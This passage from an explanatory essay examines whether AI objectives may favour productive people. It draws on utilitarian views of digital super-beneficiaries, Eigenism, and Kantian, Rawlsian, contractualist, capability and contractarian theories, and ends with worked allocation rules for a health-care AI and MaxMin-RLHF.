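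Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, people should hand over all their resources and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". Humanity would then be in the position of a patient whom a hospital saves only if she can work. Shulman and Bostrom present this demand as an implication of the theory and point out that many ethical views reject it.

They also argue that people who are not utilitarians should worry. Suppose a government pays 10 million citizens a basic income of $20,000 a year. If it then admits 990 million digital minds on equal terms and its budget stays the same, everyone gets $200 a year, which might be enough for a digital mind but not for a human. Equal votes would also give the digital minds control of the government.

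Priority for the worse off protects humans from a single super-beneficiary but not from a large number of them. With 999 digital minds and one human, a rule that adds logarithms of welfare would give each of them 0.1 of the 100 units. Prioritarianism may also favour replacing people. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could instead create ten minds, each with 100 times her welfare. A rule that adds square roots of welfare would reduce the minds' combined advantage from 1,000 times to 100 times, but it would still rank the minds higher.

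#### Group prioritarianism

Group prioritarianism tries to prevent replacement by giving priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. It adds up the welfare within each group, applies a flattening function such as the square root, and then adds the results. Suppose digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit as humans do. If humans have x% of all resources and digital minds have y%, the rule maximises

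√x + √(1000y), where x + y = 100

The best division gives humans about 0.1%, however many digital minds there are. If the function is logarithmic, humans get half.

The rule depends on how we divide individuals into groups. If everyone is in one group, it becomes ordinary utilitarianism. If each individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism and no longer protects against large numbers. The rule's defenders suggest counting groups whose membership helps to explain large differences in welfare, which would include humans and digital minds. It is harder to say whether this would include disabled people, the residents of one town or people without jobs.

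The choice of groups could also produce unfair results. For example, a society might contain a few extremely rich royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If the population is large enough, its total welfare is greater than the royals', so the rule treats the royals as the worse-off group. The rule might then rank creating one more royal above doubling the welfare of everyone else.

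Even when group prioritarianism secures humanity's share, it does not require that each person get a fair part of it. Its simplest version adds up the welfare within each group. If Ann and Ben were the only humans, Ann would get 80% of whatever the humans received.

#### A compromise over resources

Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise instead of fully following one theory. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a utilitarian, this split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that for ordinary humans the mixed policy may be more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds could create astronomical wealth.

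The difficulty is making the arrangement last once humans are the weaker party. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it, and discuss whether designing minds to consent would be wrong. They compare the arrangement to the common view that societies may protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people. Humanity's claim to its 0.01% might therefore rest on the same principle that protects unproductive people now.

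### The 2026 attack on utilitarianism

*Suicidal Compassion*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, argues that utilitarians at AI companies could endanger humanity. It says that utilitarianism recommends replacing humans with AIs if AIs can feel more pleasure per watt. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on an effective altruism forum, attributes the article to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and devised the alternative that the article proposes.

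The article's account of Shulman and Bostrom is partly accurate but selective. It correctly reports their claim that a world of super-beneficiaries would have far more total welfare, and their compromise of giving these beings 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. But it calls the human share a "terrarium" and omits their estimate that people might find this share 90% as good as keeping everything. If digital minds made the world a billion times richer, 0.01% of its wealth would be 100,000 times the world's total wealth today.

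AI Frontiers also says that they renamed the utility monster to make it more palatable. They do call the old term "pejorative and potentially offensive", but they also wanted to distinguish between a being that gains more from resources and one whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status.

The article's claim that the compromise reveals what utilitarians value most is better supported. For someone who cares only about total welfare, the human share is worth about a ten-thousandth of the future. They would accept the compromise if it made a good future even 1% more likely, but would drop it if it made a good future 1% less likely.

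Its evidence that people at AI companies would act this way is weaker. It cites one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. It also cites people with personal ties to effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible, but acknowledges that perhaps none of them endorses extinction.

Utilitarians can reply that their theory gives strong reasons to keep humans alive and in control. Nobody knows whether AIs have welfare, or whether their lives would be good. A badly aligned AI would probably pursue goals unrelated to anyone's happiness, so letting it take over could destroy nearly everything a utilitarian values. This is a strong argument against handing over control now, but like the argument from error in the hospital, it would lose its force if people became certain that the replacements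 would be happy.

Another reply defends impartiality by arguing that an unwelcome conclusion does not by itself refute it, since impartiality also required slave owners to free their slaves against their wishes. But slave owners had to stop harming others, whereas here people might have to accept their own extinction. Someone could welcome impartiality in the first case and still reject it in the second.

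### Weighting welfare by connection

The article recommends Eigenism, an alternative that Hendrycks (2026) sets out in detail in *Eigenism*. Under this theory, an agent should multiply each individual's welfare by c, that individual's connection to the agent, and add up the results. An egoist sets c at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at the same value for everyone. In Eigenism, the values fall in between and depend on how much of the agent's identity each individual carries.

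Identity here means a pattern of information, including memories, values and relationships. In a simplified version of the formula, everyone who carries a piece of information gets an equal share of the credit for it. Suppose 20% of a woman's identity consists of memories that only she and her husband have. He gets half the credit, which adds 0.1 to his weight. If another 20% is a culture she shares with 300 million people, it adds less than a billionth to each person's weight.

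Public officials should use the community's identity instead of their own to decide whose welfare to promote. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels pleasure thousands of times more intense than humans can. He answers no, because the computer has no part in the city's history, laws or relationships.

He also argues that Eigenism counts against replacing a community's residents with large numbers of AIs. Newcomers who share only generic knowledge with the community divide a fixed amount of credit, so each additional one adds less than the last. He shows that if they are also less happy than the residents, adding them makes things worse.

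The same formula can give the opposite result for super-beneficiaries. Suppose each resident has a welfare of 10 and generic knowledge makes up 1% of the community's identity. The residents' weights add up to 1, so the community scores 10. Now suppose all the residents die and are replaced by digital minds that each have a welfare of 10,000 and share only that 1% with the old community. The new score is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. Eigenism limits how much the number of beneficiaries can raise the score, but not how much the intensity of their happiness can. Excluding generic knowledge would prevent this result, but it would also remove much of the weight given to human strangers.

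Strangers already have very little weight. In Hendrycks's illustrative estimates, a typical person's own weight is about 920 billion times that of a foreign stranger, and the family dog outweighs 300 million strangers from the same culture. A stranger from one's own culture counts about 12 times as much as a foreign one. That gap is slightly larger than the ten-to-one ratio between Japanese and American lives that Mazeika and colleagues, including Hendrycks, reported for GPT-4o.

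The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that similarity is not a reason to care about someone. If two people differ only in their favourite colour, Eigenism may give you a reason to help the one who shares yours. The post also objects to dividing credit among copies, since this implies that torturing a million copies of a man already being tortured adds almost nothing bad. Hendrycks replies to some such concerns that race has a negligible effect on the weights, and that people have further reasons not to harm strangers because everyone benefits from norms against cruelty.

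Shulman and Bostrom had already noted another difficulty with favouring people who are close to us. An AI that works as someone's assistant or adviser may have closer ties to her than most humans do. Hendrycks regards this as an advantage, since an AI that shares a long history with someone would have a reason to protect her. But in his estimates, an AI companion, if it is conscious, counts about 9 billion times as much as a human stranger from the same culture.

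Eigenism also gives contribution a larger role than utilitarianism does. Hendrycks writes that individuals have the most weight for a community when they bring it "something irreplaceable". This differs from economic output. The last speaker of a language could have a lot of weight without earning anything, while a factory worker whose skills and beliefs are common could have little. As an optional addition, he suggests special protection for people who are hard to replace, such as the only doctor in a rural town.

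He gives two formulas for this protection, which can imply different choices about whom to save. Under the simpler one, losing an irreplaceable person is infinitely bad if death has a welfare of 0. The other, which also covers negative welfare, replaces w with ln(w + 1) for such a person. Saving the doctor for a life with a welfare of 10 is then worth 2.4, while saving a patient who is easy to replace for the same welfare is worth 10. If both were equally connected to the community, this formula would favour saving the other patient.

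In the longer term, Hendrycks imagines communities deciding which minds to keep running or restore after death. They would give more resources to those who had helped preserve the community and its other members, and fewer to those who had endangered it. He says people should be able to regain their standing, and communities should help lonely people form new ties. Still, someone who is isolated when the resources run out would have a weaker claim than someone with many friends, even if both would benefit equally.

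## On what grounds do theories of respect, fairness and agreement reject such selection?

A utilitarian can object to ranking people by usefulness only when the ranking does more harm than good. Immanuel Kant, John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon started from what people owe one another, and looked for principles that would hold even when breaking them was expected to increase total welfare. Their arguments protect most unproductive people more firmly than a utilitarian can, but each argument covers only certain people, and it is often unclear whether those with severe cognitive disabilities are among them.

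### Dignity and price

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), writes that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and a dignity if nothing can. Skill and hard work have a market price, while morality has dignity, as does humanity "insofar as it is capable of morality". An engineer can therefore earn more than a cleaner without being worth more as a person.

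Kant reaches this view by asking what could support an unconditional moral law. The things people want have value only because somebody wants them. If all value were like that, no law could bind everyone regardless of what they wanted. So if there is such a law, something must have value in itself, and Kant says every rational being does. He concludes that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. Paying a plumber is consistent with this rule, but borrowing money with a false promise to repay it is not, because the lender could not possibly agree to what the borrower is doing.

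This theory plainly condemns the Hartheim report, which weighed people's lives against the price of their food. It also condemns an objective that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives.

The rule against using people merely as means still permits some selection. Suppose a hospital gives its only ventilator to a surgeon rather than a retired man, because she will go on to treat other people. The hospital has not used the man. It has used the surgeon, but it has also saved her life, as she wanted. The rule would forbid killing the man for his organs, but not passing him over. A Kantian could still say that the hospital has insulted his dignity by treating her life as more valuable. The hospital could reply that it valued both lives equally and chose the surgeon for the sake of her future patients, who have dignity too.

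Dignity also gives poor guidance on whether the number of people affected should matter. If a life has no equivalent, it is unclear why saving five people should be better than saving one.

Kant's theory leaves employers free to hire and pay by skill. It also requires people to promote one another's happiness, though it leaves them some freedom over how. But he calls beings without reason "things" and gives them only relative worth as means. Newborn babies cannot reason morally, and some people with profound cognitive disabilities never will. Kant's followers often reply that such people share in humanity's rational nature. They then have to explain why belonging to a rational species matters if the original argument was about being rational.

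The word "capable" does protect people who behave badly. A lazy or dishonest man is still capable of morality, so he has the same dignity as a saint. If dignity depended on how well people behaved, the Seattle dialysis committee could have cited Kant to justify favouring churchgoers.

### Talents that nobody deserves

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argues that nobody deserves the talents they were born with or the family they were born into. He calls these facts "arbitrary from a moral point of view". A talented person may still earn more, but she cannot claim the extra income simply because she was born talented.

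To find fair principles, Rawls asks what people would agree to if they did not know their own talents, class or aims in life. He calls this imagined situation the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that this approach differs from earlier accounts of impartiality in representing a general agreement among members of a society rather than one person's judgment.

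Harsanyi gave his impartial chooser an equal chance of being anyone, so she maximised average utility. Rawls gives the parties no probabilities, and they have to live with their choice permanently. He thinks they would therefore insist on equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and would allow unequal incomes only if the inequality benefited the worst-off group. This last requirement is called the difference principle. Suppose three economic systems would pay a surgeon and a cleaner as follows:

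| System | Surgeon | Cleaner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | €30,000 | €30,000 | €60,000 |
| Moderate inequality | €90,000 | €35,000 | €125,000 |
| Large inequality | €150,000 | €34,000 | €184,000 |

If liberties and opportunities are the same under each option, the difference principle selects moderate inequality. The surgeon earns more than the cleaner because this makes the cleaner better off than equal pay would.

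Rawls also accuses utilitarians of ignoring the separateness of persons. A person can sensibly endure an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because she gets the benefit herself. Utilitarians reason about a whole society in the same way, although one person may bear the burden while another gets the benefit. When the planner made Tom work twice as much as Dick, Tom did not benefit from Dick's gain.

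But the difference principle also imposes losses on some people for the sake of others. In the example, the surgeon gives up €60,000 a year so that the cleaner can have €1,000 more. Anderson (1999) objects in *What Is the Point of Equality?* that the principle might demand considerable sacrifices from people slightly above the bottom for trivial gains to those below them.

The parties in the original position would have good reason to reject a rule that abandoned unproductive patients, since any of them might turn out to be one. They might still accept priority for nurses. Suppose 100 people, including 10 nurses, catch a dangerous disease. If the hospital chooses whom to treat first by lottery, 80 survive. If it treats the nurses first, all 10 recover and help to care for the other 90, of whom 80 survive. A patient who is not a nurse has an 80% chance of survival under the lottery and an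 89% chance if the nurses go first, so she would choose to put them first even if she knew she was not a nurse.

#### People who cannot cooperate

Rawls assumes that all citizens can cooperate fully in society throughout their lives. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he sets aside permanent disabilities severe enough to prevent this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* lists disability among the "problems of extension" that his main theory left for later.

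Under the assumption, the parties already know that they will be able to work. They therefore plan for the possibility of having few talents but not for being unable to work, which is the risk they would most want protection against. The difference principle also identifies the worst off mainly by income and wealth, so it may overlook a man with an average income who spends much of it on a wheelchair and carers.

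Stark (2007) argues that a modified version of the theory could handle many of these claims. She would keep the assumption when the parties choose principles for dividing what they produce together, but drop it when they set the minimum that society guarantees everyone. People who could never work would then have a claim of justice to that minimum, but would still seem to lack the further claim that the difference principle gives the lowest-paid workers.

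### Principles that each person could accept

Scanlon replaces the ignorant parties with people who know exactly who they are. *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, says that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement. The encyclopedia presents this as a way of understanding the demand never to treat people merely as means.

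Scanlon decides whether someone could reasonably reject a principle by comparing her objection with the objections that other individuals would have to the alternatives, without adding those objections together. In his best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones in a television station's transmitter room and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him immediately would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. A utilitarian would have to leave him there until the match ended if the audience were large enough. Scanlon would rescue him immediately, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to an hour of agony.

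The same reasoning rules out one way of giving productive people priority. Suppose an AI would let a retired woman die to save a programmer whose work spares ten million people a minute of paperwork each day. Nobody who would lose a minute a day has an objection as strong as hers, and their objections cannot be added together to outweigh it.

If the other patient is a nurse who will save three lives, however, the people she would save have as much at stake as the retired woman. Scanlon therefore allows usefulness to count in some cases. He must then explain why three lives should outweigh one if he compares only individuals. He argues that the second and third people could complain if their presence made no difference to the decision. Critics reply that this argument reintroduces the adding together of different people's claims.

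Comparing individuals one at a time can also give badly wrong results. It would seem to favour saving one person's life over preventing a million people from becoming paralysed. Scanlon considers letting numbers count when the smaller harm is nearly as serious as the larger one, but he then needs to define "nearly". In *Contractualism*, Suikkanen lists the theory's treatment of groups of different sizes, animals, and humans with limited cognitive abilities among its critics' main targets.

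People who cannot assess a principle cannot reject it. Scanlon suggests that a trustee could object on their behalf. A trustee for a man with a profound cognitive disability could certainly reject a rule that denied him treatment. But someone must first decide which beings get trustees, and Scanlon's formula does not settle that.

### Claims that do not depend on contribution

Martha Nussbaum tries to avoid these exclusions in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She draws on Sen's idea of capabilities, the things a person is actually able to do and be. Her list of ten capabilities includes living a life of normal length, having good health, forming relationships and playing. She argues that a just society must bring every citizen up to a minimum level of each. She bases this entitlement on the dignity of human beings as needy, social animals, so people do not have to earn it by reasoning well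 or producing anything.

One of Nussbaum's examples is Sesha Kittay, a woman with cerebral palsy and severe cognitive disabilities who will never support herself. Nussbaum holds that Sesha's claim to good care is as basic as anyone else's, and that society may reward contribution in other ways once everybody has reached the minimum.

This approach gives little guidance when not everyone can reach the minimum. If two patients will die without the only ventilator, both are about to fall below it. Nussbaum calls such choices tragic, because each option denies someone what justice requires. That explains why the survivor's good fortune does not cancel the wrong, but the hospital still has to choose. A society might also spend an enormous amount on bringing one person slightly closer to a minimum she can never reach.

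#### Equality as a relationship

Anderson also uses capabilities, but selects them for a political purpose. Opponents of equality have traditionally ranked people by intrinsic worth and held that superiors may exclude inferiors, despise them and make them work for nothing. She thinks the purpose of equality is to abolish such relationships, so people are entitled to whatever capabilities they need to escape oppression and take part in society as equals. The state therefore owes wheelchairs and ramps to people who cannot walk, but it does not owe free card lessons to people who play badly, because being bad at cards does not oppress them.

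She argues that "luck egalitarianism", the view that society should compensate people for undeserved bad luck, bases their claims on their inferiority. A government that paid a man extra because his talents were worthless would help him financially while telling him that he was worth less than others. The same objection applies to an AI that gave disabled people a high welfare weight but labelled them defective. For her, equality depends on the reasons people receive for a decision as well as on what they get.

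Anderson also questions whether anyone can say how productive an individual is. Michael Jordan could not have scored so many baskets if nobody had swept the court, and executives could not make so many deals if they had to answer their own phones. She concludes that "productivity attaches mainly to work roles, not to individuals". Parents and carers contribute too by raising future workers, nursing sick ones back to health and freeing other people to take paid jobs.

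A small calculation supports her point. Suppose a surgeon and a cleaner can together carry out 10 safe operations a week, and neither can carry out any alone. An AI that measured contribution by what would be lost without each person would credit each of them with all 10. The credits would total 20 for only 10 operations, so any division of the credit needs a further principle.

But this is a better argument about what people deserve than about whom to save. If the hospital can replace the cleaner tomorrow but needs a year to replace the surgeon, losing the surgeon means about 500 fewer operations than losing the cleaner, however the two should share the credit. The argument also relies on showing that people contribute more than their market value indicates, so it does not help anyone who contributes nothing.

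Anderson lets society make a decent income conditional on work for people who can work and can find a job, and she accepts unequal incomes once everyone can live as an equal. She would not make emergency care depend on people's past behaviour, so smokers would get treatment for lung cancer, though the state could tax cigarettes to pay for it. In a footnote, however, she says that some exceptions to full civic freedom and standing would be needed for people so severely mentally disabled that they "cannot function as agents". Her theory describes relations among citizens who can justify themselves to one another, and it gives less guidance on what they owe to someone who cannot.

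### Morality as a bargain

An agreement can also leave unproductive people with nothing. Contractarianism is the view that moral norms get their force from mutual agreement, and David Gauthier is one of its leading modern defenders, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues that moral principles are principles of rational choice. People who each pursue only their own interests often do worse than people who cooperate, so everyone has a selfish reason to accept some limits on selfishness, provided that others do too.

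Gauthier proposes that the parties make the largest relative concession as small as possible. Suppose Ann could produce 10 units alone and Ben 4, but together they could produce 20. Ann could demand at most 16, because Ben would walk away if he got less than 4. Ben could demand at most 10. If Ann accepts 13 and Ben accepts 7, each gives up half of the most they could have gained by cooperating. Nash's solution gives the same division here.

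Ann may not improve her starting position by making Ben's worse. If she robbed him first and then offered to cooperate, the stolen goods would not count as hers. This rule gives Ben some moral protection before he has agreed to anything, but Gauthier justifies it by the benefits of cooperating with him.

A third person, Carl, cannot produce anything and needs 3 units' worth of care. Including him would reduce what Ann and Ben can share from 20 units to 17. They would gain nothing from an agreement with him, so the theory gives them no reason to make one. Gauthier accepts this conclusion, writing that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

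Carl's position could become common. *The Intelligence Curse* and *Gradual Disempowerment* describe societies in which AI has made most people's labour unnecessary. Under a purely mutual bargain, the owners of the AI would have no more reason to include those people than Ann and Ben have to include Carl.

#### Nussbaum's criticism

Nussbaum argues that theories of this kind confuse the question of who designs the principles of justice with the question of whom they are for. Carl may be unable to negotiate, but that does not mean the rules should exclude him. She also denies that people live together only for mutual advantage, since they care about justice and one another. Everyone depends completely on other people in infancy, and many do again in old age, so a theory that starts with independent adults leaves out part of every life.

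She directs part of this criticism at Rawls, who follows David Hume in saying that questions of justice arise among people with roughly equal powers. Gauthier needs a condition like this, because nobody gains from bargaining with someone who can neither offer nor threaten anything. Rawls does not seem to need it. His parties do not know their own abilities, so they cannot bargain from strength, and he says that natural talents are morally arbitrary.

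#### Contractarian replies

One reply is that the bargainers would buy insurance, because Ann and Ben know that an accident could leave them like Carl and that they might have a disabled child. If each faces a 5% risk of needing care that costs 3 units, insurance would cost an average of 0.15 units per person, which they might gladly pay. This protects members who later become disabled and members' children, but not a disabled orphan whose parents never took part in the agreement.

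Contractarians can also count more kinds of contribution, such as the affection Carl may give his family or the patience he may teach the people around him. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argued in 2005 that cooperation depends on trust, and that a society that abandons its weakest members gives everyone else a reason to trust it less. This is plausible for many societies but, like the utilitarian argument about fear, it protects small groups less well than large ones.

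We could also treat the bargain as only one part of morality and leave Carl's protection to kindness. Hume similarly thought that we owe no justice to creatures too weak to resist us, but should treat them gently. Carl would then depend on other people's goodwill, which is the position Anderson wants to abolish.

Gauthier's theory has the advantage of addressing people who care only about themselves, whereas Kant and Nussbaum ask people to accept that everyone has dignity. But selfish people can safely ignore those who most need protection, so the theory is least persuasive as a reason to protect them.

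### When usefulness may count

Bernard Williams argued in his 1962 essay "The Idea of Equality" that the proper ground for distributing medical care is ill health. If two people are equally ill and only the richer one gets treatment, care has been distributed according to wealth, which is irrelevant. Robert Nozick replied that the purpose of an activity does not determine who should benefit from it. A gardener does not have to work on whichever lawns need him most, so a doctor would need some further reason to treat the sickest patients first.

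Michael Walzer developed a view similar to Williams's in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He divided social life into spheres such as medicine, education and politics, each with its own principles, and argued that success in one sphere should not buy advantages in another. Brock (2003), in *Separate spheres and indirect benefits*, applied this idea to health budgets. He asked whether hospitals should count benefits other than health, and whether they should count benefits to people other than the patient. Treating a nurse can produce all four combinations:

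| | For the nurse | For other people |
|---|---|---|
| Health benefit | She recovers | Her patients recover |
| Other benefit | She keeps her wages | Her employer avoids a loss |

A strict defender of separate spheres would count only the health benefits in the top row, while someone who objected to all indirect benefits would count only the direct benefits in the left column. They therefore disagree about whether the recovery of the nurse's patients is a reason to treat her first.

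Frances Kamm objects on Kantian grounds to counting some indirect benefits. In one of her cases, a doctor can save either of two people, and saving the first would also leave enough medicine to cure a third person's sore throat. Curing the sore throat would add to the total good, but Kamm thinks it should not deprive the second person of an equal chance to live, because it is trivial compared with her life. The objection would not apply if saving the first person also saved three more lives.

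*Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?* (2016) defines direct benefits as those that go to the person treated, and argues that hospitals should assess indirect benefits in the same way, so that a life saved by a nurse counts as much as a life saved by a drug. In *Justice and the allocation of healthcare resources*, Lippert-Rasmussen and Lauridsen (2010) use Scanlon's terms to defend counting effects other than health as well. They would sometimes accept worse health results to serve more urgent interests. For example, a hospital might treat a father's broken wrist before another patient's slightly worse fracture if his children would otherwise go hungry.

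Lippert-Rasmussen and Lauridsen reject objections based on fairness, Kant's rule and equal moral worth. The fairness objection, which seems at first the most serious, is that the other patient has to wait for a reason unrelated to his injury. A hospital that considers only health can be unfair in the same way. If it gives a heart to the patient who will live longer with it, the other patient does not get it because of facts he did not choose. Equal moral worth can support either side, since the children's hunger matters as much as anyone else's.

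#### Health workers in a pandemic

In March 2020 Ezekiel Emanuel, Govind Persad and colleagues proposed rules for allocating scarce treatments for COVID-19 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave priority to front-line health workers and others who kept essential services running, and said this was because of their instrumental value, not because they were worthier. They also warned against using this priority as an excuse to favour rich or famous people.

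Suppose a city has 1,000 doses of vaccine, and each dose lowers its recipient's risk of death by one percentage point. Giving the doses to 1,000 office workers prevents 10 deaths. Giving them to 1,000 nurses also prevents 10 deaths among the recipients, and perhaps 30 more among patients whom the nurses stay well enough to treat. A bank might point out that vaccinating its staff would prevent 10 deaths and save €50 million. On Kamm's view, the city should not choose whom to save on the basis of money. But if the bank promised to spend the money on a new hospital wing, it could claim to be saving patients too. Anyone who counts the patients saved by vaccinating nurses would then have to explain why this benefit is different.

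The bank's benefit is less certain. The city could also raise the money in other ways, such as borrowing or taxing, but it cannot quickly obtain more trained nurses. The case for giving nurses priority is weaker for ventilators than for vaccines, because a nurse who needs a ventilator may not return to work before the epidemic ends. Some people would still put her first out of gratitude, because she fell ill while caring for others, and that reason would apply even if she could never work again.

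Being passed over once in favour of a nurse is very different from being passed over all the time. If a health system counted usefulness in every decision, a disabled man without work might come last for a vaccine, a hospital bed and a kidney. No single decision would have to be based on the view that his life was worth less, but together they would give him the lower status that Anderson objects to. This is a reason to limit priority to particular jobs in particular emergencies, and to include the cleaners and porters whom a hospital also needs.

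### What makes people equal?

All the theories that reject selection assume that people are equals in some basic sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egalitarianism, defenders of equality first had to refute the claims of natural inferiority that others had used to discount the interests of women, the poor or other races. Equality is harder to defend when the differences between people are real.

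Williams accepted that people are not equal in skill, intelligence, strength or virtue, and considered the weaker claim that they are equal simply in being human. He argued that this claim, though it sounds too obvious to settle anything, reminds us of easily forgotten facts, such as that everyone can suffer and wants some self-respect. It also gives us reason to consider how a person's life seems to her, and not only what job she does. But societies give some desirable positions to the most talented, and Pomona College notes on his essay point out that this is hard to reconcile with the thought that talent is not essential to who we are.

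*The Problem of Basic Equality* (Kirby, 2024) explains why the assumption is hard to defend. Presumably, some property that humans have must make them equal to one another but not to other beings. But properties that seem morally important, such as rationality, come in degrees. If rationality gives people their worth, more rational people should apparently be worth more. Belonging to the human species does not come in degrees, but it is less obvious why a biological category should matter morally.

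Rawls suggested a solution based on what he called a range property. Some points inside a circle are closer to the centre than others, but all of them are equally inside it. Similarly, people with different abilities might all have enough capacity for a sense of justice to count as equals. Jeremy Waldron develops the idea in *One Another's Equals* (2017), using several ranges: autonomy, reason, moral thought and action, and the capacity for love. He thinks our attention should move back and forth between the fact that a person is within these ranges and the particular way she uses her abilities. We can then admire one person's kindness more than another's without ranking their worth.

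Sceptics ask why the boundary should matter more than the differences inside it. A university might admit everyone who scores above 60 in an exam, but a score of 61 is still not as good as 95. Richard Arneson has pressed this problem without finding a solution that satisfies him. Ian Carter's answer is that respecting someone as an agent involves refusing to measure how good an agent she is, once she has the minimum capacity. An AI that estimated each citizen's rationality to set her welfare weight would fail to show this respect, even if its estimates were perfect. Carter's argument still requires somebody to check who has reached the minimum.

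According to The New York Review of Books, Waldron's version of equality forbids distinctions like those people once drew between noblemen and serfs or between white and black people. It allows different treatment of children and adults, or of citizens and foreigners, if the reason comes from a principle that applies equally to everyone. An objective that permanently gave engineers more weight would draw a distinction of the forbidden kind. But the rule "treat first whoever can save the most other people" applies equally to everyone, so basic equality does not exclude it.

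The other theories cannot easily do without this foundation either. Waldron (2024), in *Basic and Relational Equality*, argues that relational equality depends on basic equality. If someone asks why citizens should not dominate their inferiors, the answer has to be that those people are not inferior.

Singer's principle of equal consideration avoids part of the problem, because nobody has to pass a test before their pain counts. But a professor may have more to lose by dying than a person who cannot read, if she has more plans and would get more from the years ahead. Anyone who wants to save lives without comparing these losses must still explain why the two people are equals. Some philosophers reply that no fact about people makes them equal, and that equality is a commitment we make to one another. Such a commitment does not depend on any measurement and can include people with the most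 severe disabilities, but whoever has the power to withdraw it can do so.

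## Can an objective be written that protects people who produce little?

A commitment to treat people as equals changes what an AI does only if designers write it into the AI's objective or into limits on how the AI pursues that objective. Designers can do this in several ways, and a design that protects one person can leave another worse off.

Suppose a health ministry's AI divides 100 units of care among four patients. Ann responds well to care, and her work benefits other people. Ben does similar work but gains half as much welfare from the same care. Carl responds as well as Ann but contributes nothing to others. Dina responds and contributes as much as Ann, but the AI wrongly believes that people in her group contribute nothing.

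In numbers, c units of care give Ann, Carl and Dina a welfare of 2√c each, and give Ben √c. Caring for Ann, Ben or Dina also raises other people's welfare by √c in total. The AI therefore expects a total benefit of 3√c from caring for Ann and 2√c from caring for any of the others, though for Dina the true figure is 3√c. The table shows how different rules would divide the care, and how much welfare would actually result, including other people's gains:

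| Rule | Ann | Ben | Carl | Dina | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 43 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 50.2 |
| Equal weights, with the mistake about Dina corrected | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 51.0 |
| Equal weights, with at least 22 units each | 34 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 50.3 |
| Equal weights, with a welfare of at least 6 each | 34 | 36 | 15 | 15 | 48.9 |
| Maximin | 14 | 57 | 14 | 14 | 45.4 |
| Count only the patients' own gains | 31 | 8 | 31 | 31 | 49.9 |

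### Equal weights on a common scale

The simplest design is to maximise u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, with everyone's welfare in the same units. This protects Ben, Carl and Dina from an objective that gives Ann's welfare more weight. If the objective multiplied Ann's welfare by 10, she would get 97 units and the others less than 1 each.

Even with equal weights, Ann gets more than twice as much care as anyone else. Ben gets less because he gains less from it, Carl because his care benefits nobody else, and Dina because the AI is mistaken. Correcting the mistake helps Dina but cuts Ben's and Carl's shares from 19 units to 15. The design also requires someone to measure everybody's welfare on one scale, and an error in that scale would have the same effect as unequal weights but be harder to see.

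### A guaranteed minimum

A designer can keep the same sum and add a condition:

maximise u₁ + … + uₙ, subject to cᵢ ≥ m for every person i

Here cᵢ is the care that person i receives and m is the guaranteed minimum. With m at 22, Ben, Carl and Dina get 22 units each and Ann gets the other 34. The floor protects all three, whatever the AI's reason for otherwise giving them less. It lowers the total that the AI expects by only 0.4%, and it slightly raises the actual total because it partly makes up for the mistake about Dina.

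The floor could guarantee welfare instead of care, with the condition uᵢ ≥ m. If m is 6, Ben gets the 36 units he needs to reach it. Some of this care comes from Carl and Dina, who are already above 6 and drop to 15 units each. No division gives all four patients a welfare above about 7.6, so if the designer set m at 8, the AI would have no permitted option.

A floor on care also can't be met when the patients all need the same ventilator. The ministry could instead guarantee each patient a minimum chance of getting it. If the minimum were 10%, the AI would give Ann a 70% chance and the others 10% each. How well this protects Carl depends on who sets the minimum, and a ministry short of money has a reason to set it low.

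### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarians would maximise g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where g is a function that rises more slowly as welfare increases, such as the logarithm in the earlier calculation for Ann and Ben. Maximin is the extreme case:

maximise min(u₁, …, uₙ)

If everyone else is better off than these four patients, maximin gives Ben 57 units because he gets the least welfare from care. Carl and Dina get 14 units each, less than with equal weights, and total welfare is almost 10% lower. Maximin protects people who are badly off, and producing little does not by itself make someone badly off.

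Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied maximin to the training of language models on human ratings. They proved that ordinary training, which fits one reward model to everyone's choices, must serve a group worse than training for that group alone would, if the group's preferences are distinctive enough. The minimum shortfall is proportional to ε(1 − η), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η is the group's share of the raters. If the group shrinks from half of the raters to one in eleven and ε stays the same, the minimum shortfall nearly doubles.

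Their method first sorts the raters into groups. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts her choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats until the groups settle. It then looks for the policy π, meaning a way of answering, that maximises

min(R₁(π), …, R_K(π)) − β × D(π)

Here R₁ to R_K are the average scores that the K groups' reward models give the answers. D measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the weight given to D. Each training step improves the answers for whichever group currently has the lowest score.

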